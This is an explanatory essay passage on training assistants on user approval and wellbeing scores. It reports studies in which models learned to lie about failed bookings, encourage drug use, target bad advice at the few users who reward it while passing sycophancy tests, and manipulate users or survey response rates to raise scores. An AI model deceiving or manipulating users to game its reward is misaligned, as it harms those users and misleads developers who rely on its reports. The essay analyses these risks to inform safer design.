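In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced worse behaviour by training small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings. The model learned to say that failed flight bookings had succeeded, because users gave a thumbs-down when they heard about an error. It also learned to encourage drug use when users wanted to take drugs and would reward encouragement.

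In a further test, only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and gave them bad advice, while still advising everyone else properly. Standard sycophancy tests showed no change. The risk is greater for an assistant with a long memory, because what it remembers about the runner helps it work out whether she rewards flattery as well as tailor its advice to her.

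The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data to the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. When Williams and colleagues let a model write out its reasoning before it replied, that reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A developer therefore can't treat a model's statement that it is serving a user's wellbeing as evidence that it is.

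All the users were simulated, and the researchers admit that one of the settings was unrealistic. The experiments show what training on approval can produce when some users reward harm, but not how often real users reward it.

### Changing the person to fit the score

Training targets that look further ahead than approval have a weakness related to approval's. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might work better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up eating badly and be truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when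 she made her original request.

The paper puts numbers on a similar case, in which a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first step, which scores −100. After that he likes conspiracy content, and each further step scores 100. Over H steps, the total is:

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

This is positive whenever H is more than 2, so a system that adds up how Bob feels at each moment will convert him if it looks three steps ahead. Looking only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it encourages other harms, such as clickbait that pleases people once and disappoints them later. A developer can't remove the problem just by choosing a longer or shorter horizon.

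Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a flaw in each. Four of the targets match choices that the developer of the runner's assistant might make.

| Whose judgment sets the score | What it would mean for the runner | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Please her as she is that day | The assistant gains by making her easier to please |
| Hers at the start | Pursue her January goals | She can't outgrow them, even for good reasons |
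| Hers at the end | Do whatever she will approve of in June | Any influence counts as good if it wins her approval |
| Every version of her that could exist | Act only if all of them would prefer it to having no assistant | The assistant may be unable to do anything |

The second row is a problem for supporters of declared goals, because it shows that an assistant can have a reason to influence its user even when the goal is fixed. In the paper's example, Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant that scores itself by this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even after he finds that he can't stand the life. The cases are small and invented, so they prove that the incentive exists but don't show how strong it would be in a real assistant.

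Goal progress is simpler to game. Suppose 40% of people who aim to run three times a week succeed, compared with 90% of those who aim to run once. An assistant scored on the share of goals people reach can more than double its score by persuading everyone to aim for one run instead of three. If the developer counts runs instead, the assistant can raise its score by encouraging people with bad knees to run. The developer could score the assistant on goals recorded before people start using it, but then it would get no credit for helping someone give up a goal that no longer suits her.

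An assistant can game a wellbeing questionnaire too. It could remind the runner of her successes just before the survey arrives, or teach her to expect less. The developer can make this harder by sending surveys at random times and hiding the schedule from the assistant. The developer can also leave some measures out of training, such as sleep or reports from friends, and check whether they improve along with the score. If life satisfaction scores keep rising while people sleep worse and see less of their friends, the developer has a reason to stop training on them.

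### Who answers, and who reads the answers

Any score from follow-up surveys depends on who replies. Imagine 1,000 users, half of whom are thriving and rate their lives 8, while the other half are struggling and rate theirs 4. The true average is 6. If 60% of the thriving users answer and 20% of the struggling ones do, the survey average is:

(300 × 8 + 100 × 4) / 400 = 7.0

Now suppose that the assistant annoys the struggling users, and only 5% of them answer the next survey. The average rises to 7.7 although nobody is better off. A model in training could learn to drive unhappy people away without anyone noticing, because that raises its score just as helping them does. The developer should therefore count everyone who started, pay a random sample of non-responders to answer, and treat a fall in replies as a warning. Uneven dropout occurred in the trial that blocked mobile internet, where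 the people who dropped out had worse mental health at the start than those who stayed.

Privacy makes this harder. To train on follow-ups, a developer has to link what people say about their moods, sleep and regrets to what they told the assistant in private. An employer or a former partner could do a lot of harm with such a file. Anderson and colleagues want the surveys to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible, but almost every improvement described here needs more data, including answers from the start, background facts for the predictions, and answers from people who stopped responding and had to be tracked down. People with the most to hide will probably refuse. An assistant would then learn least about someone who is hiding a drinking problem from her family, even though bad advice could hurt her more than most.

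Anderson and colleagues reply that developers already rely on unaudited signals, such as engagement and retention, that can shape people's lives. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't make the new file any safer. A developer that only wants to know which of two assistants is better for people needs to know which version each person used and how they answered, but doesn't need to read their conversations.
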